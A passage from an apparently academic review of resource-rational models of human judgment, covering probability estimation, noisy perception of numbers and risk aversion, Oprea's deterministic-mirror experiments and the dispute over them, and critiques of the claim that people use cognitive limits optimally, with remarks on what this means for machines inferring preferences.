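If people pull every estimate toward 50%, the pulls on the two added terms cancel the pulls on the two subtracted terms. In experiments by Costello and Watts, the sum calculated from people's estimates averaged close to zero. For sums in which the pulls do not cancel, the results differed from zero in the direction the model predicts. People's judgments are therefore inconsistent in a systematic way that a list of separate fallacies would not predict.

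The two models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance that an icy day is also frosty. Under probability theory plus noise, people divide the number of samples they read as both icy and frosty by the number they read as icy, so noise affects both counts. Under the Bayesian sampler, they imagine only icy days and then move their estimate toward 50%, as they do for other probabilities. Zhu and colleagues had 59 students estimate conditional probabilities for the weather in England, and used the estimates to calculate four sums that should be zero under the noise model whatever its settings. The Bayesian sampler predicts positive values for "icy" and "frosty", which are rare and go together, and negative values for "normal" and "typical", which are common and go together. Seven of the eight results differed from zero in the predicted direction. When the models were fitted to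 each student's average judgments, the Bayesian sampler fit best for 40 students and the noise model for 18.

Other results make this advantage less certain. In a second experiment, with 84 students and less closely related kinds of weather, the sums were near zero. This fits the noise model, but the Bayesian sampler's predictions were also close enough to zero that the data couldn't rule them out. The Bayesian sampler fitted 52 students' averages best. But when Zhu and colleagues looked at individual answers, it fitted best only if they limited the number of samples to about 17. With 24 or more, the noise model did better in the second experiment. They also point out that a noise model in which people imagine only icy days would make the same average predictions as the Bayesian sampler.

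Nor does a good fit show that people's judgments are as rational as they could be. Using the same prior for "icy", "frosty" and "icy and frosty" implies contradictory beliefs about the three. Zhu and colleagues describe a consistent prior that is about as easy to apply, but someone who used it would make coherent judgments on average and would not commit the conjunction fallacy more often than chance. The model fits people only because it assumes the cruder prior. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the crude one may be more practical, because in everyday life it is often unclear whether an event is simple or a conjunction. (Does a coconut that breaks count as knocked off?)

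The number of samples, $N$, is also fitted to the data rather than derived from a time cost. Average estimates are not enough to determine $N$ and $b$ separately, because many pairs of values give the same average. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* proposes measuring $N$ from how much a person's repeated estimates of the same probability vary.

### Which possibilities come to mind first?

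The models so far assume that samples are fair draws. In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017) assume instead that people find each new possibility by changing the last one, as in the resource-rational model of anchoring. Here the possibilities are explanations rather than numbers, and a person judges the probability of a category by the share of steps spent on explanations in that category.

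Their running example is a patient with fever, nausea and fatigue. A person might have to judge the probability of:

- a gastrointestinal disease
- food poisoning, stomach flu or any other gastrointestinal disease
- gastroenteritis, stomach cancer or any other gastrointestinal disease

All three descriptions cover the same diseases, so the answers should match. In the model, naming examples makes the chain start from them. Suppose food poisoning is twice as plausible as a cold, and stomach cancer is less plausible than either. A chain that starts at food poisoning and considers a cold moves there only half the time, so it tends to stay among gastrointestinal diseases. A chain that starts at stomach cancer always moves to a cold if it considers one, and so leaves the category. Typical examples therefore raise the estimate (subadditivity), and atypical examples lower it (superadditivity). Both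 effects fade as the chain gets longer.

The hedging and noise models produce subadditivity when people judge each part separately, as with the three causes of death, but they cannot explain why mentioning stomach cancer would lower a single estimate. The chain could also explain why weak evidence for something makes people think it less likely. In a simulation, learning that the patient's grandmother had stomach cancer lowers the estimate for gastrointestinal disease, because the news gives the chain a poor starting point.

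Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether both effects appear in one task. They asked 59 people to imagine that a friend sees a table in a scene, and to estimate within 20 seconds the probability that the scene also contains an object beginning with C. Some versions of the question gave typical examples (a chair, a computer and a curtain), and others gave atypical ones (a cannon, a cow and a canoe). Across 12 such scenes, typical examples raised estimates and atypical ones lowered them, compared with questions that gave no examples. Defining the category by first letter was a good choice, because people could have taken the examples as a hint about what belongs in a vaguer category.

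The experiment supports the claim that the starting point matters, but gives less support to the claim that people stop early because thinking takes time and effort. The best-fitting chain had 230 samples, far more than the one or few that Vul and colleagues had in mind, although many would repeat the same possibility. Later experiments in the paper only partly confirmed the predictions about time pressure and mental load. A successor model, *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023), uses dependent samples to explain choices, confidence and response times as well as probability judgments.

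### Why a rough sense of number can look like dislike of risk

Many people turn down small bets with slightly better than fair odds. Expected utility theory usually explains risk aversion by assuming that each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before, so the utility curve bends. But any smooth curve is almost straight over a few dollars. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that a curve bent enough to explain caution over small bets would also make people refuse hugely favorable bets whenever the possible loss was moderately large.

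Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, explain the caution without a bent curve. They start from experiments in which people judge the number of dots in a cloud without counting. Errors grow roughly in proportion to the number, so telling 20 dots from 22 is about as hard as telling 40 from 44. This is what one would expect if the brain represents a number by its logarithm plus a constant amount of noise. Khaw and colleagues assume that people have the same kind of impression of a written amount $X$ when they judge a gamble quickly:

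$$r_X \sim N(\log X,\ \nu^2)$$

People's rough impression of an amount matters when they have to weigh it against a probability and don't do the arithmetic. They can still tell that $22 is more than $20, because they can read and compare the numerals.

Someone with a noisy impression should also use what they know about the amounts that usually come up. An impression of an unusually large payoff is more often too high than too low, so the best estimate lies closer to a typical amount. If the logarithms of the usual amounts have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best estimate of $X$ is proportional to $e^{w r_X}$, where

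$$w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \nu^2}$$

Now suppose the person can have $C$ for sure or $X$ with a known probability $p$. To earn the most on average, they should gamble whenever $p$ times the estimate of $X$ exceeds the estimate of $C$. Because of the noise, this happens with probability

$$P(\text{gamble}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\log(X/C) - \tfrac{1}{w}\log(1/p)}{\sqrt{2}\,\nu}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one-half at zero.

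Khaw and colleagues illustrate the formula with a participant in a 1951 experiment who could pay 5 cents for a 50% chance of winning $X$. With $\nu = 0.07$ and $\sigma = 0.26$, $w$ is about 0.93, and 10 cents typically seems only 1.91 times as large as 5 cents. The gamble is fair when $X$ is 10 cents, but the model predicts that the participant accepts it only 31% of the time. It predicts an even split at 10.5 cents, close to the participant's actual 10.7. At 10.3 cents the gamble is the better option on average, yet the predicted acceptance rate is only 42%. A Boltzmann model with utility equal to money cannot consistently favor the worse option like this.

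This policy also earns as much as any rule based on the same impressions could, over the whole range of gambles this person expects to meet. If the brain shrank large numbers by a fixed formula, people could learn to reverse it, but they cannot reverse noise.

### Testing the noisy-number account

The formula depends only on the ratio of $X$ to $C$, so doubling both amounts should not change people's choices. Khaw and colleagues gave 20 students several hundred choices each between a sure amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of a larger one. They avoided round numbers so that the students would not work out the answer. When the choices were plotted against the ratio, the curves for the different sure amounts nearly coincided, except that the curve for $31.40 was somewhat flatter. For 19 of the 20 students, the data favored a single curve over separate ones.

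This result also counts against the standard human model. A Boltzmann model with a curved utility function adds the same amount of randomness whatever the stakes, so choices should become more consistent as the amounts grow. Khaw and colleagues fitted this model to each student's choices, using the same number of parameters as in their own noisy-number model. The data favored the noisy-number model by more than $10^{26}$ to 1.

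A second prediction is that the same noise should make people both less consistent and more cautious. The students whose choices were more random tended to be more risk-averse. Garcia and coauthors replicated this, and also found that people who were worse at comparing clouds of dots made more random and more cautious choices about money. If caution were a taste, we wouldn't particularly expect it to go with poor judgment of dots. Several experiments have found that people take fewer risks while memorizing letters or numbers, but in another, by Olschewski and coauthors, the memory task mainly made choices more random.

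The prediction about stakes holds only within limits. Holt and Laury found that people became more cautious when real payoffs rose to hundreds of dollars, where diminishing returns may begin to matter. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2022), Khaw, Li and Woodford asked people how much they would pay for a gamble instead of having them choose. The size of the stakes then affected both whether people sought or avoided risk and how strongly they did so, which the researchers attribute to a further effect of noise.

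In the basic model, the amount of noise is given, and only the use of the noisy impression is optimal. In efficient coding, the brain also makes the best use of the limited number of levels it can distinguish, by spreading them over the range of amounts that usually occurs. Similarly, a kitchen scale can show finer differences than a truck scale with the same number of marks because it covers a smaller range. In Khaw and colleagues' version, noise is proportional to the spread of the usual amounts, $\nu = k\sigma$, where a smaller $k$ means greater capacity. Frydman and Jin found that people did choose more consistently when an experiment used a narrower range of payoffs.

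Under this formula, $w$ equals $1/(1+k^2)$, which no longer depends on the range. Narrowing the range should therefore make people more consistent but leave their break-even point unchanged. If the range of payoffs in the 1951 example halved on a logarithmic scale, the participant would still break even at 10.5 cents but would accept the fair gamble only 16% of the time instead of 31%. A study could test this by varying the range and measuring both consistency and the break-even point.

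### How is this different from prospect theory?

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, describes many of the same choices. It has two main parts. A value function measures gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now. It flattens out in both directions and is steeper for losses, a feature called loss aversion. A weighting function then replaces each probability with a decision weight that is too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. Together, these produce the pattern of risky choice described earlier, known as the fourfold pattern:

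| | Small probability | Large probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | People gamble | People play safe |
| Loss | People play safe | People gamble |

The theory takes the shapes of these curves from people's choices without explaining why anyone would have them. The noisy-number account derives several of these shapes. In this account, people play safe with gains because the larger payoff seems smaller than it is. The larger loss shrinks in the same way, so people gamble with losses.

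Imprecision about numbers also explains why wording matters. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, people imagine receiving 1,000 and then choose between 500 more for sure and an even chance of 1,000 more or nothing. In another, they receive 2,000 and choose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. Both problems offer the same final amounts, either 1,500 for sure or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, yet most people take the sure option in the first and the gamble in the second. Someone with exact numbers could add everything up and see that the problems are the same, but someone with only a rough impression of each amount makes a different error in each problem.

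If the impression of a probability is noisy too, the weighting function follows. Khaw and colleagues assume noise in the log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and show that when the noise and the usual range are both small, the best decision rule uses the weight

$$\pi(p) = \frac{\alpha\, p^{\theta}}{(1-p)^{\theta} + \alpha\, p^{\theta}}$$

with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Economists had already used this formula to fit people's choices. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\theta = 0.6$, for example, a probability of 10% gets a weight of 21%, and one of 90% gets 79%. This gives a reason why people overweight rare outcomes they read about, whether or not those outcomes are extreme.

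The model is weakest on loss aversion, which it produces only if people expect losses and gains to come in different sizes. Khaw and colleagues leave open whether such expectations are realistic. Until someone measures these expectations, the model can accommodate loss aversion but does not predict it.

### The same pattern without any risk

If these patterns come from difficulty with numbers, they should also appear when nothing is uncertain. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this with sets of 100 boxes. In one task, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. The lottery version paid the contents of one box drawn at random. The other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, always paid the average of the 100 boxes, here $22.50. Participants valued each version by choosing between it and a rising series of simple payments. Valuing a mirror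 at anything other than the average is a mistake that loses money, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors. The mirrors produced the fourfold pattern about as strongly as the lotteries did. Loss aversion also appeared with mirrors, although they could not cause a loss at the relevant points. People who departed further from the average for lotteries also departed further for mirrors. The results held in further experiments with easier arithmetic, a different way of eliciting values, and better-paid university students. Oprea concludes that much of the pattern consists of mistakes and that policymakers should not treat it as a preference.

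The noisy-number account predicts this result because in that model people multiply a rough probability by a rough amount, and a mirror requires the same multiplication. Oprea's paper does not offer such a mechanism. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objects that the paper never discusses how complexity would lead to the same predictions as prospect theory.

The more serious criticism is that many participants may not have understood the task. Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalyzed the data and found that 75% of participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The similarity between lotteries and mirrors came from these participants, who also chose clearly inferior options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies.

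Confusion alone can create the fourfold pattern. Suppose four in five participants value mirrors correctly and the rest each pick an amount at random between $0 and $25. The average valuation would be $4.50 for a mirror worth $2.50, and $20.50 for one worth $22.50. The averages would make it look as if everyone overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones, even though the median participant valued both mirrors correctly. Some participants may also have mistaken the mirrors for lotteries, in which case their answers would reflect their attitude to risk.

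Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the pattern disappears only if one both excludes everyone who made an error and uses the median. Among the quarter of participants who made no errors, the pattern still appears in the mean valuations of mirrors and in statistical tests that do not rely on the mean. In a shorter reply to Data Colada, Oprea adds that the paper does not reject prospect theory, which has always been a description of behavior, and that the dispute is over what the theory describes.

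Both sides' results can be true. Some people who understand the instructions still misvalue mirrors, though a typical one may not. Those who do are enough to show that prospect-theory patterns do not always reflect tastes, but the results do not show what share of the patterns are mistakes. A system that infers one person's preferences cannot rely on a group average that may mix careful people with confused ones.

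### What is left to taste?

The accounts divide behavior between taste and error in different places:

| Account | Treated as error | Left to taste |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian sampler, or probability theory plus noise | Probabilities pulled toward 50%, and inconsistencies between them | All wants, including attitude to risk |
| Chain of hypotheses | Probabilities that change with the examples mentioned | All wants, including attitude to risk |
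| Noisy numbers | Caution over small gains, gambling over small losses, effects of wording | The value of wealth, including caution over large stakes |
| Prospect theory | Nothing, unless one adds a claim about which parts are mistakes | Everything, if one reads its curves as preferences |

The first two accounts describe how people report probabilities, but not how they use them to make choices. If someone says that a flood has an 18% chance and buys expensive insurance, a machine using the Bayesian sampler with eight samples and $b = 1$ would infer that their mental model puts the chance at 10%. But it would also have to determine which number the person acted on, and neither account specifies this. The purchase shows less fear of floods if they acted on 18% than if they acted on 10%.

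When a person perceives numbers noisily, the same average choices can support opposite conclusions about whether an assistant should gamble on their behalf. The participant who breaks even at 10.5 cents behaves on average like someone with exact numbers and a utility of $x^{0.93}$. An assistant that treated this curve as the person's real preference would choose a sure $100 over an even chance of $205, and over 100 such decisions it would give up about $250 on average. The person would want the assistant, which can multiply exactly, to take the gambles if their caution came from noise, but not if they really dislike risk.

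More choices of the same kind would locate the break-even point more precisely but wouldn't show which conclusion is right. The assistant would have to look at how consistent the choices are, whether the person becomes more cautious when distracted, or how they value a payment that only looks like a gamble. Even if all the caution were noise, the assistant couldn't learn from small bets how the person feels about large risks, because in this model the curvature of their utility function doesn't affect choices about small ones.

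## Can the claim that people use their limits optimally be tested?

The accounts of anchoring, extreme events and rough numbers all describe people as making good use of limited means. That description combines three claims:

- Limits on time, memory or precision cause the bias.
- People change how they think when thinking becomes more costly or more valuable.
- People think as well as anyone with the same limits could.

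A person's limits can cause an error even when the person doesn't use them optimally. For example, a student with five seconds to multiply eight numbers may give a bad estimate because time ran out, even if the student also used those five seconds badly.

Researchers can test whether a limit causes an error by easing the limit and seeing whether the error shrinks. Children younger than about 8 to 12 often fail to combine what they see with what they have learned. Bejjanki and Aslin report that six- and seven-year-olds do this as well as adults when the task is simple enough, so in harder tasks they may lack memory or self-control rather than the right method. The evidence that limits cause anchoring is weaker, since time limits and sleepiness had little effect on it.

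There is better evidence that people adapt. They put less effort into estimates when the experimenter charges for time. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* (Callaway, Lieder and colleagues, 2018) found that people's planning strategies changed with the structure of the environment as its model predicted. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) explains the way people break a task into parts as a compromise between the value of the solution and the computation needed to plan it.

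People may not adapt to their own limits in the same way. *Older adults select different but not simpler strategies than younger adults* reanalyzes the choices of 60 younger and 62 older adults in 105 problems involving risk. It uses a model in which each person picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff after subtracting a penalty for mental effort. If thinking gets harder with age and people adapt to that, older adults should prefer simpler strategies than younger adults do. The strategies they preferred were different but no simpler, and the study concludes that cognitive factors do not explain the difference.

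Only the claim that people use their limits optimally requires knowing the best procedure a person could have used, and which procedure is best depends on what the modeler assumes about the mind.

### Can a modeler make any behavior look optimal?

To count as resource-rational, a heuristic only has to be better than the others the brain can carry out. A modeler who assumes that the brain can carry out only the heuristic people use therefore makes that heuristic optimal by definition. Assigning a large enough penalty to the computation that every alternative requires has the same effect. Nobody does this openly, but a modeler who chooses the operations and penalties after seeing the data can come close to it without intending to.

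The journal that published Lieder and Griffiths's 2020 article printed 25 commentaries with it, and several raise this problem. One is by the three researchers behind the Bayesian sampler and a coauthor, Sanborn and colleagues. They compare three explanations of biased probability judgments:

| Explanation | Why it would be resource-rational |
|---|---|
| People average the probabilities of two events instead of combining them correctly | Averaging is more accurate when the probabilities are noisy |
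| People's judgments follow the mathematics of quantum probability | It takes less capacity to represent many events |
| People judge from a few mental samples | Each sample takes time |

The three explanations probably can't all be right, though each has a resource-rational justification. Sanborn and colleagues find the explanation based on sampling limits the most convincing, but they conclude that only experiments for which the explanations predict different results can decide between them.

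It can even be unclear whether effort is a cost or a benefit. In *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation*, people planned ahead and adapted, but not optimally. The optimal model predicted that they would skip more trials when the environment was poor, but they did not do so to a significant extent. They also used strategies that took more effort than spreading their resources evenly. The study suggests that effort can be rewarding in itself, as it is for people who do hard puzzles for fun. A modeler who can count effort as either a cost or a benefit can explain both too little thinking and too much.

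People often make too little use of probabilities that an experimenter states outright. The neuroscientist Dobromir Rahnev points out that the same choices could come from people who misperceive the probabilities and then decide optimally, or from people who perceive them fairly well and then decide badly. He therefore argues that a claim about human rationality needs a model with no adjustable parameters, in which, for example, researchers have already determined how each person misperceives probabilities. Very few papers meet this standard.

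Rahnev also objects that Lieder and Griffiths switch between two positions. They introduce optimality as "a methodological device", a way to generate precise models, but they also write that people's ways of deciding seem surprisingly resource-rational. In their reply, Lieder and Griffiths side with Rahnev. They write that the assumption of optimality is not a substantive claim about the mind, and that people may be far from rational in some situations. The success of their models, they write, can show only that the assumption is useful, not that people are optimal. The assumption helps researchers search through an otherwise endless set of possible mental processes.

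### How far from the optimum are people?

For some simple decisions, researchers can calculate the optimum without estimating any mental cost. Suppose someone watches a cloud of dots, decides whether most are moving left or right, and earns a point for each correct answer until the session ends. In the standard model, the person adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer mistakes but slower answers. If the person sets the threshold that earns the most points per minute, their error rate $\varepsilon$ and decision time must satisfy

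$$\frac{DT}{D} = \left[\frac{1}{\varepsilon \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}} + \frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\right]^{-1}$$

Here $DT$ is the average time spent gathering evidence, and $D$ is the rest of the trial, including pressing the button and waiting for the next set of dots. *Optimality and some of its discontents* (Holmes and Cohen, 2014) uses this curve because it applies to any person and any level of difficulty. Someone who gets 10% of answers wrong should spend 17% as long deciding as on the rest of the trial, or about a third of a second if the rest takes two seconds. This percentage should not exceed 19% at any error rate.

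The formula has no parameter to adjust, so people can fail the test, and they often do. Holmes and Cohen describe some experiments in which people came close to the optimum and others in which they did not. People who miss it typically gather too much evidence. Rahnev and Denison (2018) reviewed research on perceptual decisions and described eight kinds of suboptimal performance, including unjustified confidence and poor trade-offs between speed and accuracy.

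But even this test assumes that people want what the experimenter rewards. Someone who gets 10% of answers wrong should spend 17% as long deciding as on the rest of the trial if wrong answers carry no penalty, but 49% as long if each one loses a point. A person who spends 49% is taking almost three times too long by the experimenter's scoring, which has no penalty, but their timing is perfect if they dislike being wrong as much as they like being right. A machine trying to learn what this person wants would face the same ambiguity. More trials of the same kind would not resolve it, but other evidence of how much the person minds mistakes might.

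Planning is harder to study because most of it can't be observed directly. Researchers make each step visible by hiding the payoffs and having people click to uncover them. Lieder and Griffiths report that people in these experiments achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they took, but that their individual steps agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time.

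These two figures are compatible if many steps are nearly as good as the best one. Lieder and Griffiths make the related point that there is little pressure on evolution and learning to find the best procedure when many others do almost as well. The higher figure is the relevant measure of how well people plan. But a machine that infers what people want by treating each step as optimal would rely on an assumption that failed for almost half of the steps.

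### Fixing the limits in advance

Researchers can avoid choosing limits to fit the behavior by measuring the limits separately. Lieder and Griffiths mention tests of processing speed and working memory, and biological facts such as how fast a neuron can fire. They hold that the optimum becomes a standard for judging people's reasoning only once researchers have established the limits in this way. As an example, they cite a model by Howes and colleagues that uses people's working memory capacity, the penalty for misremembering and the time it takes to look up a forgotten item to predict how many items people choose to memorize.

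Independent measurements can also count against an account. Lieder and Griffiths report that Beck and colleagues argue the noise measured in the brain is too small to explain how variable and inaccurate people's decisions are. Beck and colleagues propose that the brain uses approximations with systematic errors, rather than making the best use of noisy signals. This challenges any account that attributes errors mainly to noise, including the noisy-number account of caution over small bets, unless the relevant noise arises somewhere other than in single neurons.

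Experimenters can also vary the cost of thinking, as in the experiments that charged for thinking time. Such an experiment can show that people respond to the charge, but the charge is added to whatever burden thinking already imposed on them. To calculate the optimum, one would still need to know the size of that burden or show that it is too small to matter.

When researchers cannot measure a limit, Lieder and Griffiths want them to judge a model by how well it predicts things it was not designed to explain. One success is the new heuristic that Lieder's program discovered. It applies to low-stakes choices among several bets in which one outcome is much more probable than the others. The person checks what each bet pays for that outcome and takes the first bet that pays enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used it specifically in the kind of choice for which it was optimal. Since the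 strategy was new, nobody could have chosen the assumptions in order to reproduce it. (Fixed parameters are a harder test, because a model can predict the right kind of strategy and still need new values for each task.)

In another commentary, Bates, Sims and Jacobs would let modelers assume only a limit on how much information the mind can store or pass on. The same mathematics would then have to cover perception, memory and choice. Lieder and Griffiths reply that some limits differ in kind, such as limits on time and on memory. That seems right, but allowing several kinds of limit makes it easier to explain any behavior by choosing a limit that fits it.

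Cvetomir Dimov suggests taking the limits from cognitive architectures, which are computer models of the whole mind that researchers refine over hundreds of tasks. Dimov also proposes assuming that people are optimal and asking which limits would make their behavior optimal. Lieder and Griffiths welcome both ideas. Assuming optimality is a reasonable way to estimate someone's limits, but the same data cannot then serve as evidence that the person is optimal.

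### Errors that limits may not explain

Davis and Marcus, a computer scientist and a psychologist, doubt that limits explain much of human error. People drive drunk and die taking selfies, though the risks clearly outweigh the benefits. Parachutists have forgotten to pull the ripcord. People recognize hundreds of faces from high school decades later but can't remember where they parked three hours ago, and Davis and Marcus don't see how optimal use of limits would predict which is easier. Their best argument is that ordinary people trained in memory techniques can remember far more than usual, so their usual performance cannot be the most that a human brain allows.

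Lieder and Griffiths answer that even the rule that works best on average will sometimes lead to too little or too much thought, so a few disasters do not refute the claim that people use their limits optimally. They agree that the brain's capacity alone does not explain failures of memory, and suggest that memory is better suited to tasks that mattered in human evolution, such as navigation and dealing with other people, than to memorizing ten-digit numbers.

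The point about averages is correct, but using it requires knowing how a rule performs across all the situations a person meets, and nobody has measured that. Appealing to evolution makes the problem harder, because past environments are difficult to observe. A defender could also say that learning memory techniques would take most people more time than using them would save. That might be true, but it would also have to be measured.

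Davis and Marcus also accuse Lieder and Griffiths of confirmation bias for listing mainly favorable cases. Lieder and Griffiths deny this and point to the departures from optimality they included. They acknowledge that researchers may avoid studying behavior that looks hopelessly irrational, or leave unsuccessful analyses unpublished, but say they have seen no evidence of this.

Mandelbaum and colleagues raise a different kind of case. With too little time or memory, a person might not move far enough toward the right answer, but some people move away from it. In a 1975 study, Christians read a fake news article about newly discovered letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted that Jesus was not the Son of God. Those who believed the article came away with stronger faith. Lieder and Griffiths point to existing rational models of such polarization. In at least one type of model,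 people decide that the unwelcome evidence comes from an unreliable source. Mandelbaum and colleagues had already objected that this cannot explain people who accepted the evidence, so the case is still a problem for the claim that people use their limits optimally.

Their other example is an illusion of weight. People lift a 250-gram box, then lift it together with two 30-gram boxes of the same size. They report that the single box feels heavier than all three together, though it can't be. Lieder and Griffiths reply with a model in which people estimate an object's volume and density, pull both estimates toward what is typical, and multiply them.

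The model can produce the illusion. Suppose a person expects a volume of two boxes and a density of 200 grams per box. Their estimate of volume depends one-quarter on what they perceive and three-quarters on what they expect, and their estimate of density depends equally on both. The single box then seems to have a volume of 1.75 boxes and a density of 225 grams per box, so it feels like 394 grams. The stack seems to have a volume of 2.25 boxes and a density of 152 grams per box, so it feels like only 341 grams. But this explanation requires people to be quite unsure of the volume, even though they can see whether they are lifting one box or three. If they know the volume exactly, the model always predicts that the stack will feel heavier. An experimenter could test whether people are unsure enough by asking them to judge the volume separately.

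### Whose goal, and why this standard?

A resource-rational analysis starts with the modeler's description of the problem a person is trying to solve. Szollosi and Newell argue that this works for a cash register, whose programmer decided what it is for, but not for people, who can see the same situation in endlessly many ways and set themselves a new problem each time. If the modeler's description differs from the person's own, the modeler will calculate the optimum for the wrong task. Lieder and Griffiths reply that the ability to see a problem in different ways is itself a mental resource, and that their method could explain how people use it.

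That is more a plan for future research than an answer to the objection. The objection is especially relevant to reward inference, where the person's goal is unknown. A laboratory researcher can at least pay participants to pursue a particular goal, but a machine watching someone at home has to infer the person's goal and limits together.

The philosopher Matteo Colombo asks why anyone ought to be resource-rational. One well-known argument for the classical norms is that someone whose beliefs violate the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. It is not obvious that such arguments still apply when thinking takes time and effort. Colombo also asks when a departure from the resource-rational optimum counts as an error. If people may use heuristics to choose their heuristics, they will sometimes miss the optimum without being irrational, so the theory needs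 to specify how large a departure is acceptable.

Lieder and Griffiths answer that expected utility theory justifies their standard, since a resource-rational mind gains the most utility it can over a lifetime. They agree that sweeping statements about human rationality mean little, and propose that any assessment should state the person's goals, limits and environment. To judge whether behavior is close enough to optimal, they suggest including the choice of heuristic in the analysis, but they do not give a threshold.

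They also want to redefine "cognitive bias" as a departure from resource rationality rather than from logic, probability theory or expected utility theory. An anchored estimate would then not be a bias if stopping early was worthwhile. This would make the term harder to apply, because researchers can check an estimate against probability theory today but would then have to know how much effort thinking takes for that person. The change would also make no difference to a machine that has to allow for the error, because the person's estimate would still differ from the one they would have given after thinking longer, whether or not stopping early was sensible.

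### Is the best procedure too hard to find?

Some problems are intractable, meaning that the computation they require grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no brain could solve large cases exactly. In a game where each player has three possible moves, assigning a probability to every combination of moves takes nine numbers for two players but about 3.5 billion for twenty. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij has long argued that rational models often assign people intractable problems. Lieder and Griffiths cite this work as a reason to study the best procedure a brain can run instead of the ideal answer.

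But a procedure that is easy to run may still be hard to find. If designing a heuristic takes 50 yes-or-no choices, there are about a million billion possible heuristics. No general shortcut is certain to pick out the best one, so evolution and learning may not have found it. Lieder and Griffiths concede that deciding optimally how to decide is even less tractable than making the decision optimally, so they expect people to be only roughly resource-rational. Rahnev adds that to calculate the true optimum, a researcher would have to describe every environment that has shaped a person's mind, including those of their ancestors.

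This objection makes exact optimality implausible, but it supports the claim that limits cause biases, because people who cannot compute the exact answer must approximate it. It may also help with the problem of modelers choosing limits freely. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) observes that models of bounded rationality generally assume a limit on the mind and work out its consequences. The paper instead examines what any computational procedure can do. A limit that follows from the difficulty of the problem applies to every mind and leaves the modeler nothing to adjust. However, such a limit shows only that people must take some shortcut, not which one, and different shortcuts lead to different biases.

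To predict a particular bias, researchers have to propose a mental shortcut and work out when using it makes sense. The philosopher Thomas Icard and the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman did this for reasoning about causes. According to Lieder and Griffiths, they showed that considering only the one to three most relevant factors is often the best use of limited resources. Their analysis also explains why people overlook alternative causes more often when they predict what will happen than when they work out why something happened. Experiments can check for that difference, even if nobody can establish that ignoring the other factors is the best a brain could do.

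## Do the separate accounts add up to one model of a person?

The accounts of anchoring, extreme events and rough numbers might share only the principle of resource rationality, with researchers working out afresh what it means for each task. Or they might be parts of one model of a person, with parameters such as the time cost of a mental step or the precision of the person's sense of number. In that case, a researcher could measure those parameters in one task and use them to predict the same person's errors in another.

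Lieder and Griffiths make the weaker claim that the rational use of limited resources is a unifying principle and a way of building models. The evidence supports this claim, because the principle has produced working models of many biases. But there is little evidence for shared parameters, and most of it comes from tasks that closely resemble each other.

### Do the fitted limits carry over to new tasks?

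The anchoring model's developers fitted its step size and its time cost, which determines the number of steps, again for nearly every experiment:

| Experiment | Number of steps | Average step size |
|---|---|---|
| Given anchors, 15 quantities | 29 | 22.4 |
| Own anchors, 19 questions | 8 | 10.1 |
| Own anchors, with / without a memory task | 14 / 60 | 11.7 |
| Own anchors, unpaid / paid | 5 / 9 | 18.0 |
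| Number of countries in the United Nations | 17 | 488.2 |
| Given anchors, unpaid / paid | 5 / 1,000 | 11.6 |
| Plausible and implausible given anchors, unpaid / paid | 188 / 781 | 0.01 |

The developers attribute part of this range to payment and other differences between the experiments, but don't estimate how large a part. They also attribute some of it to the questions, because people may consider possible answers to one question in single units and to another in hundreds, and a few large steps can cover the same distance as many small ones. The developers therefore think similar values might have fit every experiment if they had known how finely people divide up the possible answers.

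For small steps, halving the step size means the person has to take about four times as many. Each step covers less distance, and because the old and new values are closer in plausibility, the person also moves the wrong way more often.

But this trade-off cannot explain the jump from 5 to 1,000, because both numbers come from one experiment with the same questions and the same step size. Taken literally, they mean that payment made people think 200 times longer. As with the memory task, the data probably do little to constrain the larger number. The values also differ between ordinary conditions. For people who generated their own anchors, the model needs 60 steps of size 11.7 in one experiment, when there was no memory task, and 5 steps of size 18 in another, when there was no payment. By the four-to-one rule, those 5 steps are worth about 12 of the smaller ones, which is only a fifth of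 60. The two experiments used different questions, but a parameter that describes a person should stay the same when the questions change.

Lieder and colleagues had more success reusing parameters for utility-weighted sampling. They fitted the parameters to described gambles from the prediction competition, then used the same values to simulate the Allais paradox, the fourfold pattern, and purchases of lottery tickets and insurance. The simulated people buy a Powerball ticket about half the times they consider one, and agree to pay 130% of the expected loss for insurance 37% of the time, so the same person can plausibly do both. With these values, however, the simulated Allais effect was too weak, and Lieder and colleagues write that fewer samples would have brought it closer to the data.

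They also fitted the learning version of the model to people's choices between doors, then used the fitted parameters to predict which payoffs came to mind first and how often people thought each one had occurred. This is a good test because the memory data weren't used in the fitting. The model reproduced the main biases in memory, but one fitted value is hard to believe. It implies that people began the experiment expecting an average payoff of 560 points, when the best payoff in the first experiment was 40.

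### Do the accounts assume the same mental operations?

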